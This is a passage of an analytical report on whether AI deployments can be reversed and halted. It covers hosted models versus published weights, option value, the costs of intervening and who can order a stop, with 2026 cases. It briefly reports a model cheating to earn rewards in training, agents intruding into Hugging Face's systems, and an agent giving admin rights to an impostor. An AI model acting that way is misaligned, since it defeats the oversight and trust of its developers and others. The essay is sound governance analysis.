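Even this lake can recover if managers act early. Martin counts the water as murky once P exceeds 0.5, and the farms need an inflow of at least 0.1 to make a profit. At that inflow, P still falls as long as it is below about 0.87. Between 0.5 and 0.87, the lake is murky but can still clear if managers cut the inflow to 0.1 in time. Managers who can cut the inflow faster also have a larger viability kernel, so a shorter latency can make a problem reversible as well as less harmful.

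Whether a lake can recover also depends on which losses people refuse to accept. In Martin's simplest version, cost is the time the lake spends murky, and any policy that makes the farms unprofitable has infinite cost. In another version, farm losses only add to the cost, and the best policy is to cut the inflow below the farms' break-even level for a while and then raise it. If farms around the hysteretic lake needed an inflow of 0.2 to break even, a fully murky lake could never recover under the first version, because it clears only when the inflow is below 0.14. Under the second version, it could recover at a high but finite cost.

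Neither version includes what the managers spend on changing the inflow. Martin treats this spending as external and assumes that they can afford it. Her measure would therefore give the same score to a government that restored its benefits payments in a month for $1 million and one that spent $1 billion to restore them in the same time, although their control over the system differs.

### Hosted models, lost skills and published weights

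AI deployments can resemble any of the three lakes. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a contractor controls, and customers use it over the internet. At first, this kind of deployment is much like the reversible lake, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a US government order at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It also asked Amazon Web Services, which offered both models, to revoke access in every region, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that by 9:59pm,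 requests to either model returned an error that pointed customers to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Stopping the models therefore took no more than 4 hours and 38 minutes from the order. It also mostly restored the earlier situation, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Opus 4.8 was still running. If the order had come after three years, many customers might have rebuilt their work around Fable 5, and Anthropic might have retired Opus 4.8. A withdrawal also can't remove what people have already made or learned with a model. If someone had used Fable 5 to find a serious flaw in a bank's software, they would still have known about the flaw after the shutdown.

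The withdrawal was only partly reversible. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Schenck 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). But it returned with temporary usage limits and a new filter that blocked sensitive requests and sometimes harmless ones. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* quotes a benchmarking group, BridgeMind, whose debugging score for the model fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified that result, but if it is even roughly right, some customers got back a product that was much worse for their purposes.

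An institution that has lost its skilled staff is more like the hysteretic lake. Suppose a benefits office gives 80% of its cases to an AI system, and its clerks stay competent by handling the other 20%. This arrangement could work for decades. If the office instead gives every case to the AI system for ten years, it can't restore that arrangement by giving 20% of the cases back to clerks, because nobody is left who can do them. Like the lake with an inflow of 0.3, the office can be in very different conditions with the same division of work.

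How quickly an office can return to working without AI can depend heavily on how many trained people remain. Suppose the office needs 1,000 trained clerks, training takes a year, and each trained clerk can teach four new ones a year. With 200 clerks left, the office is back to 1,000 after one year. With 10 left, it has 50 after one year, 250 after two and 1,250 after three. With none left, it can't recover this way and has to reconstruct the work from documents or find teachers elsewhere. Dismissing the last ten clerks saves ten salaries but may make a three-year recovery impossible. Real recovery would probably be slower than in this example, because training is less tidy and good clerks aren't always good teachers.

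Publishing a model's weights is the form of deployment closest to irreversible. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. Taking down the download page limits new copies from that source but doesn't affect existing ones. Suppose 5,000 people have downloaded the weights and the developer persuades 99% of them to delete their copies. Any one of the remaining 50 can put the weights online again. Even if all 5,000 agreed, nobody could verify that they had deleted their copies. The developer can undo the release only if it acts before anyone it can't reach has a copy, and for a popular model it may have only minutes.

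If Fable 5's weights had been public, the order of 12 June could have closed Anthropic's own service that evening, but foreign nationals with copies could have kept using the model. Similarly, if someone steals a hosted model's weights, people with copies may be able to keep using it after the service closes.

Some harms from published weights can still be reversed. If attackers might use a model to find flaws in hospital software, defenders can look for the same flaws and repair them. Copies of the model remain, but the hospitals may end up as safe as before. If a model helps people make a biological weapon, a comparable repair may not exist or may take many years. The reversal cost therefore depends on what people want to restore. It is effectively infinite if they want nobody outside the company to have the model, but it may be finite if they want hospitals to be safe from it.

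The irreversibility of publishing a model also has an advantage. Fable 5's customers lost access for 19 days because of a decision they had no part in. A hospital running its own copy of a published model would not lose access this way. That gives the hospital control over its own tools, which some people would regard as more control, but it reduces society's ability to halt the model everywhere.

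### What it is worth to be able to go back

Economists can put a value on reversibility before a deployment with quasi-option value, which Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced in 1974. It is the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision.

Suppose deploying an AI system brings a benefit of 10 now and later brings either a further gain of 60 or a loss of 80, with equal probability. If the deployment is irreversible, its expected value is 10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 80 = 0. If the government waits until it knows which outcome to expect, it gives up the 10 but deploys only in the good case, so waiting is worth ½ × 60 = 30. Without the chance to learn, deploying and never deploying are both worth 0, so the chance to learn adds 30, which is the quasi-option value.

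Now suppose the government can deploy at once and, in the bad case, reverse the deployment at a cost of c before the loss occurs. The expected value is 10 + ½ × 60 − ½ × c = 40 − c/2. This is better than waiting only if c is below 20, because the expected cost of reversal, c/2, must be less than the 10 gained by not waiting.

This calculation assumes that reversal works. Suppose that c is 10, but there is a one in four chance that the attempt fails and the government loses 80 instead. The average loss in the bad case is then 27.5, and deploying is worth 26.25, which is less than waiting. A government that assumes an untested reversal plan will work may therefore deploy when it would do better to wait.

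It can also be worth paying in advance to keep c low. If keeping the old staff and software would reduce c to 10, with no risk of failure, deploying would be worth 35 minus the cost of keeping them. The government should be willing to pay up to 5 for this if the alternative is to wait, and up to 35 if waiting is impossible and deployment would otherwise be irreversible.

Irreversibility lowers the value of acting now, but acting may still be best, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) emphasise in *Quasi-Option Value*. If the chance of the bad outcome were 10% instead of 50%, irreversible deployment would be worth 10 + 54 − 8 = 56, and waiting would be worth 54. Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where postponing action allows more warming. The same would be true of delaying an AI system that could save patients' lives this year.

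Estimates of quasi-option value vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, and estimated the cost of committing now instead of a year later at more than 75% of the average amount people were willing to pay. There are too few studies to assume that the value for AI is either large or negligible.

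The case for waiting depends most on whether people would learn anything in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent when people can get the information without the development, and dependent when they can get it only by going ahead. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil.

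If the government can learn only by deploying, waiting in the example is worth nothing. The government would know no more later than it does now, and since the later outcomes average −10, it would still not deploy. Deploying reversibly is then the best of these choices for any c below 80. The government may also be able to learn enough from a small trial. Suppose it deploys at a tenth of full scale, learns whether the case is good or bad, and expands only in the good case. Even if it can't reverse the trial, the expected value is 1 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 8 = 27.

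| Choice | Value if waiting teaches | Value if only deployment teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy irreversibly at full scale | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 30 | 0 |
| Deploy, with reversal at cost c (up to 80) | 40 − c/2 | 40 − c/2 |
| Run an irreversible trial at a tenth of the scale | 27 | 27 |

Trials are one reason not to treat deployment as all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that some standard conclusions need changing when people can choose any level of development between none and all.

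Developers can learn some things about an AI model before they release it, but other things only once it is in use. Testers can measure how good a model is at hacking before release, although OpenAI's tests in July 2026 did real damage. Anthropic said that it and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet within three days of the release the government believed it had found a way around them. Anthropic disputed how much this mattered.

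Trials reveal less about effects that appear only at scale, so early testing can't fully resolve Collingridge's dilemma. If one benefits office tries an AI system for a year, the government can learn how often the system makes mistakes, but not how hard it would be to go back to using clerks after every office had dismissed them. During the trial, clerks in the other offices would still be there to help.

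## What it costs to intervene, and who pays

A government may be able to halt its AI benefits system in time and then go back to using clerks, yet leave the system running because a halt would cost too much. This intervention cost falls on the people who depend on the system as well as on those who halt it. It is separate from the cost of restoring an earlier condition, since even a short halt that leaves nothing to restore can be expensive.

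### Power that nobody can afford to use

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), measured power by how much one person can change what another does. Someone who stands on a street corner and orders drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would keep to the right anyway. A policeman who sends them down a side street does have power over them. Dahl expressed the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

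M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that people respond in a certain way if the person with power acts, and p₂ is the probability that they respond that way if he doesn't. In one of Dahl's examples, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so M is 0.98. M is zero when acting makes no difference and negative when it backfires, as when a father's request that his son mow the lawn always makes the son go swimming instead.

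Dahl's measure of power, M, is the same whether or not he would get into trouble for failing a student who skipped the holiday reading. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a good measure of power must also include the cost to one party of acquiring or using the power and the cost to the other of refusing to comply.

Whether a company obeys an order to halt an AI system depends partly on the cost of obeying and the penalty for refusing. Suppose a regulator orders a company to halt a faulty system for a week, which would cost it $50 million in sales. The company may well pay a $10 million fine and carry on, but it would probably obey if the fine were $100 million.

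Now suppose the fine is so high that an order would stop the system with a probability of 99%. Without an order, there is a 1% chance that the company halts it anyway. The regulator's power over the company is then 0.98 on Dahl's measure, close to the maximum. But hospitals use the system to schedule operations, and a week without it would do $300 million of damage, while the fault will do about $60 million of damage before an update removes it. Hardly any official would order a halt. If the chance that one does is 2%, the chance that the system stops is:

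0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

Discovering the fault has raised the chance of a halt from 1% to only about 3%, even though the regulator could make a halt almost certain.

Leaving the system running is the right decision on these figures, but the public still suffers $60 million of damage. If the hospitals had kept a manual schedule that cut the cost of a week's halt to $20 million, the regulator could have ordered the halt and left the public $40 million better off, minus the cost of maintaining the schedule. That maintenance cost is an example of what Harsanyi called the cost of acquiring power. AI companies pay such costs too. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new safety monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it monitors, whether or not anyone has to stop that activity.

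### Four kinds of loss

The most obvious cost of intervening is lost service. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026). The daily figure is a rough estimate of what customers would lose if all of Anthropic's models stopped for a day, but it could be too high or too low. Customers who can switch to another company's model would lose less than they pay. A hospital that pays $1,000 a day for a model might have to cancel operations worth far more. The figure also leaves out people who use the models for free.

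Estimates of what it costs to shut down a country's internet have similar limits. A common method multiplies the country's daily output by the share that depends on the internet. If a country produces $1 billion a day and 10% of that depends on the internet, the estimate is $100 million a day. This counts postponed purchases as losses but leaves out harms such as patients being unable to reach a doctor. It also assumes that each day offline costs the same, although businesses that can survive one day may not survive ten. Since an internet shutdown cuts off hosted AI models along with everything else online, its cost is a rough upper limit on the cost of cutting off those models alone.

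Developers and their investors also lose some of their return on investment. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. According to Bloomberg Opinion, OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to spend $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing power through the end of 2030. Spread evenly over the 51 months from October 2026, that is about $25 billion a month.

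This figure would overstate what the two companies would lose by pausing training for a month, because they could use many of the same chips to serve customers. But it leaves out the income that a delayed model would have earned. Economists would exclude any money that the companies can't get back whether they pause or not, but a company that owes fixed monthly payments and has no new product to sell may still run out of money.

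A developer that pauses may also fall behind its rivals. If it has a three-month lead and pauses alone for two months, its lead shrinks to one month, but it keeps the whole lead if its rivals pause too. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Even talk of slowing down can worry customers, as Hornstein reported in September in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Lost position is probably the hardest of these losses to estimate, because doing so would require predicting how rivals would respond.

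The fourth loss comes from political resistance. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had caused trouble that April, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and their protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying subscribers within days. An estimate of the lost service based on capability would have been close to zero, because GPT-5 was generally more capable than GPT-4o.

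The GPT-4o episode shows how a group that cares intensely can make an intervention difficult for whoever ordered it. The protesters were probably a small minority of ChatGPT's users, and those happy with GPT-5 had little reason to campaign for it. OpenAI might have held firm, though, if it had removed GPT-4o as an emergency safety measure.

Adding up all four losses would overstate the total loss to society. Rivals gain some of the position that a pausing company loses, and people often protest over the loss of a service, which has already been counted. But a company that would lose its lead, or a minister who would lose an election, still has good reason to avoid intervening.

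### The decision-maker's share

Whether anyone intervenes depends less on the total cost than on how much of it falls on whoever has to decide. A decision-maker who considers only their own interests will halt a system if:

q × h > c

Here q is the probability that the warning is right, h is the harm the decision-maker would personally avoid if it is right, and c is the cost to the decision-maker of a halt.

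Suppose a warning about an AI system has a 50% chance of being right, and the fault would do $1 billion of harm if the warning is right. The expected harm is $500 million. Halting the system would cost $200 million, of which the developer would bear $150 million and its customers $50 million. Society should halt the system. But if the developer would have to pay only $80 million in fines and damages for the harm, a halt would save it an expected $40 million and cost it $150 million, so it has good reason to keep the system running.

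| Who decides, and under what arrangement | Cost to the decision-maker | Harm the decision-maker expects to avoid | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears every cost and every harm | $200 million | $500 million | Halt |
| The developer | $150 million | $40 million | Carry on |
| The developer, when customers have a free backup | $150 million | $40 million | Carry on |
| The developer, when a public fund would pay it $120 million to halt | $30 million | $40 million | Halt |

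The backup cuts the total cost from $200 million to $150 million, but the developer saves nothing, so its decision stays the same. The fund changes the decision even though the total stays at $200 million. But the fund may also reward companies for selling systems that need halting, so it might be better to make the developer pay for more of the harm. In this example, the developer would halt the system if it faced more than $300 million in fines and damages.

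According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of a new technology tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people or companies, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across society. The beneficiaries therefore have strong reasons to oppose an intervention, while each person it would protect may have only a weak reason to support it.

### What developers gave up in 2026

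OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work in 2026 because of safety concerns. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It also delayed a new model, Astra, because of the model's hacking skills. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

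Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the next flagship model, and that more than 100 further employees were changing jobs as part of the same effort.

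| When | Company | What it stopped or gave up | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Recent training of Mythos Preview, after signs that the model was cheating to earn rewards | Three days of training |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Changes to the tasks it uses in reinforcement learning | About a month |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
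| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | The first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks planned |

The length of the September pause comes from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

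A company that pauses voluntarily presumably expects to gain more from the pause than it gives up. Neither company has published what its pauses cost, so the record shows how long they were willing to wait but not how much money they were willing to lose. OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents, when continuing would have had its own drawbacks, such as bad publicity or new regulation. OpenAI might not pause for an equally serious warning that nobody outside the company had heard about.

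Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. It suggests that falling behind rivals may be less of an obstacle than it seemed when Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise. But the company could easily afford to wait, having raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares 11 days before he announced the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

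None of the pauses in the table involved withdrawing a model that customers were already using, so they are weak evidence of how willing a developer would be to withdraw a popular product. They also don't show whether a developer would stop training for a year.

### Why the price rises with dependence

The number of people affected by halting an AI system can grow much faster than the system's workload. Suppose a benefits office handles 100,000 cases a week. In the first year, the AI system handles 20,000 of them, and the clerks have enough spare time to take those on, so a week's halt delays nobody. By the fifth year, the system handles 80,000 cases, and the remaining clerks can take on only 5,000 more. A week's halt would now delay 75,000 people, although the system's workload has only quadrupled.

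Dependence on a particular supplier doesn't have to grow in the same way. Bloomberg Opinion reports that Microsoft and Meta, two of Anthropic's big customers, cut back their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems. It also cites a survey of 200 companies in which cheaper models with published weights accounted for more than a third of AI use, up from 23% a year earlier. Companies that switch could probably manage without Anthropic more easily, though they may be just as dependent on AI.

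The cost of correcting a technology can fall while the cost of halting it rises. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people who want to regulate pollution often lose at first but tend to win later, because the damage becomes harder to deny as the activity grows and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. By the time governments made manufacturers clean up car exhausts, banning cars would have been ruinous, but manufacturers could fix the exhausts while drivers kept their cars. The same might be true of an AI system with a fault that its developer can remove while the system is running. This helps only if the correction comes before the damage is irreversible.

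### Croy's objection

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that are easy to correct. Croy objected that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can spend all their resources on finding and fixing errors. To decide how much to spend, a developer needs to know what monitoring will cost, how much damage the errors will do and how long correction will take. These are hardest to estimate when the technology is new. In Collingridge's own example of the car, nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air pollution.

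Collingridge thought people could avoid this difficulty by judging a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it would interact with the world. Croy replied that the errors might prove rare or trivial, in which case the money spent on flexibility would be wasted. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be as reasonable or better.

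His objection is strong against exact figures but much weaker against ranges and rankings. Croy himself rejected the idea that people know either nothing or everything about a technology's future. It was much easier to predict the consequences of the electric car in 1990 than those of the car in 1908. He recommended pursuing a variety of approaches while knowledge is scarce, and making sure some are easy to correct.

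Suppose a government is choosing between two AI systems for administering benefits. With the first, it would keep enough clerks to run a basic service, and halting the system for a week would cost between $5 million and $40 million. With the second, it would keep no clerks, and a week's halt would cost between $60 million and $900 million. Both ranges are wide, but they don't overlap, so the first system would be cheaper to halt.

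A government can also use ranges to decide when the extra flexibility is worth buying. The first system saves between $20 million and $895 million for each week that the government has to halt it. If it costs $30 million more a year to run, it is worth the extra money when the government expects more than a week and a half of halts a year, but not when it expects less than about six hours. Between those two figures, the ranges are too wide to tell. The government also has to predict how often it will need to halt the system, so Croy's objection still has some force. But some of these costs, such as the clerks' wages, are familiar even when the technology is new.

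### When a stop is too cheap

People generally have more control when intervening costs less, and that control can be worth many false alarms. If a stop costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm when the warning is right, stopping is worthwhile whenever the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right. Even if only 2 of 100 such warnings are right, acting on all of them costs $100 million and prevents $200 million of harm.

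The calculation goes wrong when the person who orders the stop doesn't bear its cost. Suppose an official can halt a hospital system at no personal cost and does so 50 times a year. Each halt costs the hospitals $2 million, and only one of the 50 prevents any harm, which would have cost $30 million. The hospitals have lost $100 million to prevent $30 million of harm, and the government might respond by taking away the official's power to halt the system, even in a real emergency.

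The andon cord on Toyota's production lines is similar but creates better incentives. Any worker can pull it to stop the whole factory, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that nobody may punish them for doing so, so the worker risks little by stopping. Toyota pays for the lost production and for many of the defects that workers miss, which gives it reason to care about both unnecessary and missed stops.

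A stop that causes little disruption can also fail because people get used to it. OpenAI planned to release Astra with monitoring that automatically stops possibly unauthorised activity, and it warned users that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may then have to review the action before the task continues. Suppose such a monitor checks 100,000 tasks a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and it stops all 10 along with 1% of the harmless ones. Only about 10 of the roughly 1,010 daily stops are then justified. Each review may take only a minute or two, but someone who has seen 99 false alarms will probably approve the next action without much thought. If users approve half of the dangerous actions, the monitor prevents only 5 of the 10 while interrupting about 1,000 harmless tasks.

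Anthropic found a similar problem among human reviewers, who had wrongly dismissed some of its automated monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. As a result, those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company didn't attribute these mistakes to earlier false alarms, though it said that by the spring, problems were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

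## How many actors can intervene

Suppose two countries each have five bodies overseeing a national AI benefits system: the ministry, a regulator, an auditor, the developer and a claimants' association. In the first country, any of them can halt the system alone. In the second, all five have to agree, so a single refusal keeps it running. Both governments could truthfully report that five bodies have a say in halting the system.

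Breadth therefore depends on both the number of actors and which combinations of them can bring about a halt. Social scientists have long had ways to measure the latter for voting bodies.

### Coleman's three indices

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, analysed how much power the rules of legislatures and the United Nations Security Council give to their members and to the body as a whole. He distinguished a member's power to start an action from its power to block one. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) gives the formulas.

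In a body with n members, each member either supports an action or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of supporters. Let w be the number of combinations that are enough for the body to act, and let sᵢ be the number of those that would no longer be enough if member i dropped out. Then:

- the body's power to act is A = w / 2ⁿ
- member i's power to prevent action is Pᵢ = sᵢ / w
- member i's power to initiate action is Iᵢ = sᵢ / (2ⁿ − w)

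Pᵢ is the share of successful combinations that depend on member i. Iᵢ is the share of unsuccessful combinations that would succeed if member i joined.

Each of the five bodies that oversee the benefits system can support or oppose a halt, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. A is the share of these that produce a halt. If any one body can halt the system, A is 31/32, because only the combination with no supporters fails. If a halt takes a majority, A is 16/32, because 10 combinations have three supporters, 5 have four and 1 has five. If all five must agree, A is 1/32.

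| Rule for halting | Power to act | Each member's power to prevent a halt | Each member's power to initiate a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 31/32 | 1/31 | 1 |
| A majority | 16/32 | 6/16 | 6/16 |
| All five | 1/32 | 1 | 1/31 |

An actor can have the power to prevent a decision without having the power to initiate it. The International Monetary Fund's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has enough votes to block them. Leech calculates that this gives the United States total power to prevent such decisions but almost no power to initiate them. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain over the fund's design, warned in 1943 that a similar rule would limit the Americans' ability to make changes as much as it strengthened their ability to stop them. Similarly, a regulator whose consent is needed to halt an AI system may look powerful but be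 unable to halt anything.

Counting each combination once is equivalent to assuming that every member is equally likely to support or oppose a halt, regardless of how the others vote. Few real bodies behave like this, but Leech explains that the assumption reflects each member's right to vote either way, not how people actually vote. Coleman also cautioned that his analysis could help predict behaviour but couldn't do so by itself.

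A fatal accident near Boston shows that people may not intervene even when any of them could. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, so five people standing beside one have a power to act of 31/32. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the marked button, and that he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The power to act was the same in both accidents, though two cases can't show that the campaign worked.

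### Separate rules for halting and restarting

Each index measures the power to make one decision. Leech describes an example of Coleman's in which any farmer beside a stream can decide alone to pollute it, but a decision to stop the pollution would probably need a majority. With five farmers, the power to act is 31/32 for polluting and 16/32 for stopping. AI companies are in a similar position if any one of them can release a dangerous model but a halt needs wider agreement.

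The same system can score very differently for halting and restarting. If any one of the five bodies can halt the benefits system but all five must agree to restart it, the power to act is 31/32 for halting and 1/32 for restarting. Faulty payments would stop quickly, but one body could leave claimants without money for months by refusing to agree to a restart.

Letting a majority restart the system wouldn't solve this by itself. If any one body could halt it again five minutes later, the system would still run only while nobody objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor who can order a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. For the benefits system, a similar rule might let any of the five bodies halt payments for 72 hours, after which payments would resume unless a majority voted to extend the halt. The rule would also have to require new evidence for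 each further halt, so that one body couldn't order a new one every 72 hours.

One government order was enough to withdraw Claude Fable 5, but restoring it required both a new filter from Anthropic and the government's agreement. Perez observes that laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about this kind of staged restart.

Breadth also depends on how much AI activity people want to halt. One company can stop its own model, but stopping the development of more dangerous AI everywhere requires every capable developer to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If five developers were capable of the work and each decided independently, the power to stop all of it would be 1/32, because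 only one of the 32 possible combinations of decisions has all five stopping.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by a small council, initially the United States and China, because a smaller group can change the rules more easily. If both countries had to agree, the council's power to act would be 1/4. Adding three countries with vetoes would cut it to 1/32. Coleman found a similar effect in the UN Security Council. Its original rules left it almost unable to act, and it lost still more power to act when it grew. But a smaller council also leaves more countries without a vote on how others develop AI.

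### Whether the actors are independent

Five actors who all rely on the same information may be little better than one. Suppose a halt is necessary, any of the five can order it, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. If they judge separately, the chance that at least one acts is:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

If the actors all read the same report and reach the same conclusion, either all of them intervene or none does, and the chance that any of them intervenes is only 50%.

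Most cases probably lie in between. If the five actors follow the same report half the time and judge separately the other half, the chance of a halt is about 73%. Two fully independent actors would have a 75% chance, so these five are worth slightly less than two. This equivalent number of independent actors is a more accurate measure of breadth than a simple count, but calculating it requires an estimate of how often the actors would make the same mistake.

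Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft. Two crashes killed 346 people. An organisation chart would have shown two bodies able to find a fault, but the regulator was relying on Boeing's work. To avoid this problem, NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that could endanger astronauts. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same for AI supervisors, paid from a pooled fund so that no company can cut off funding to the people who scrutinise it.

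Hugging Face provides a better example of independence. In July 2026, its security team detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. The team used its own evidence, so the failures in OpenAI's monitoring made no difference. However, it could protect only Hugging Face's systems, and the agents kept running on OpenAI's side until OpenAI began to stop them.

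### When one actor can stop too much

The more people who can halt a system alone, the more likely it is that one of them will halt it by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone else. If each member acts on their own judgment, the group will take the action more often than is best, even if all the members care only about the common good, because one member who overestimates the benefits can act however many others disagree.

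Suppose each of the five bodies has a 60% chance of supporting a halt when the system is dangerous and a 10% chance of wrongly supporting one when it is safe. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Supporters needed | Chance of a halt when the system is dangerous | Chance of a halt when it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 41% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.001% |

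The rule that gives the highest power to act isn't always best. Suppose failing to halt a dangerous system costs $100 million and halting a safe one costs $2 million. If half of the systems that raise concern are dangerous, letting any one body halt a system costs about $0.9 million per case on average, less than requiring two or three supporters. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, that rule costs about $0.8 million per case, while requiring two supporters costs about $0.25 million. Requiring three costs about $0.33 million because it misses more dangerous systems.

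Independence has a drawback here too. If any one of the five bodies can order a halt, a safe system has a 41% chance of being halted when they judge independently, compared with 10% when they all rely on the same report. But under majority rule, independent judgment makes both halting a safe system and failing to halt an unsafe one less likely than a shared report does.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone when any one of several could take the same action. For AI, the principle might be more useful for releasing a model than for halting one. If five companies have each built a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own safe to publish, there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. A mistaken halt may last a few days, but nobody can recall published weights. It therefore seems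 reasonable to let one actor order a short halt but require several to approve an irreversible release. Rocket launches have a similar rule, in which controllers poll every station beforehand and one "no-go" is enough to hold the launch.

Restricting who can order a halt can be dangerous. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider whose clothing had caught in an escalator was strangled. But systems also need to check who is giving the order. Perez also cites a case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's, which anyone who knew that name could have done.

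### Who can intervene at the end of 2026

Many organisations can inspect a frontier AI system or warn about it, but far fewer can stop it. Perez reviewed 40 laws, standards, company policies and other documents on governing AI, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. Only three of those are aimed at a system in operation: the EU's AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam. Most of the other four concern access to a service.

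A developer's staff can stop a hosted model everywhere, because the company controls it and usually decides who can use it. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit the companies to delaying development or withholding a release in some circumstances. According to Perez, none provides for halting a model that is already running, although Anthropic halted Fable 5 while it was running. An organisation that uses a hosted model can stop only its own use.

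Cloud companies can shut down servers they operate, but their customers may be able to move the work elsewhere. None of the laws Perez reviewed covers those servers, their chips or their power supply. Chip suppliers can refuse to sell more chips, but this doesn't stop the ones already in use. Researchers have proposed chips that would need regular authorisation to keep working, which would let the manufacturer or a regulator halt them.

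Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *Article 91*, published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets it request documents, and *Article 92* lets it evaluate models, including through independent experts and with access to source code. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is closer to ordering a product recall than to switching a model off directly, and it covers only the European market.

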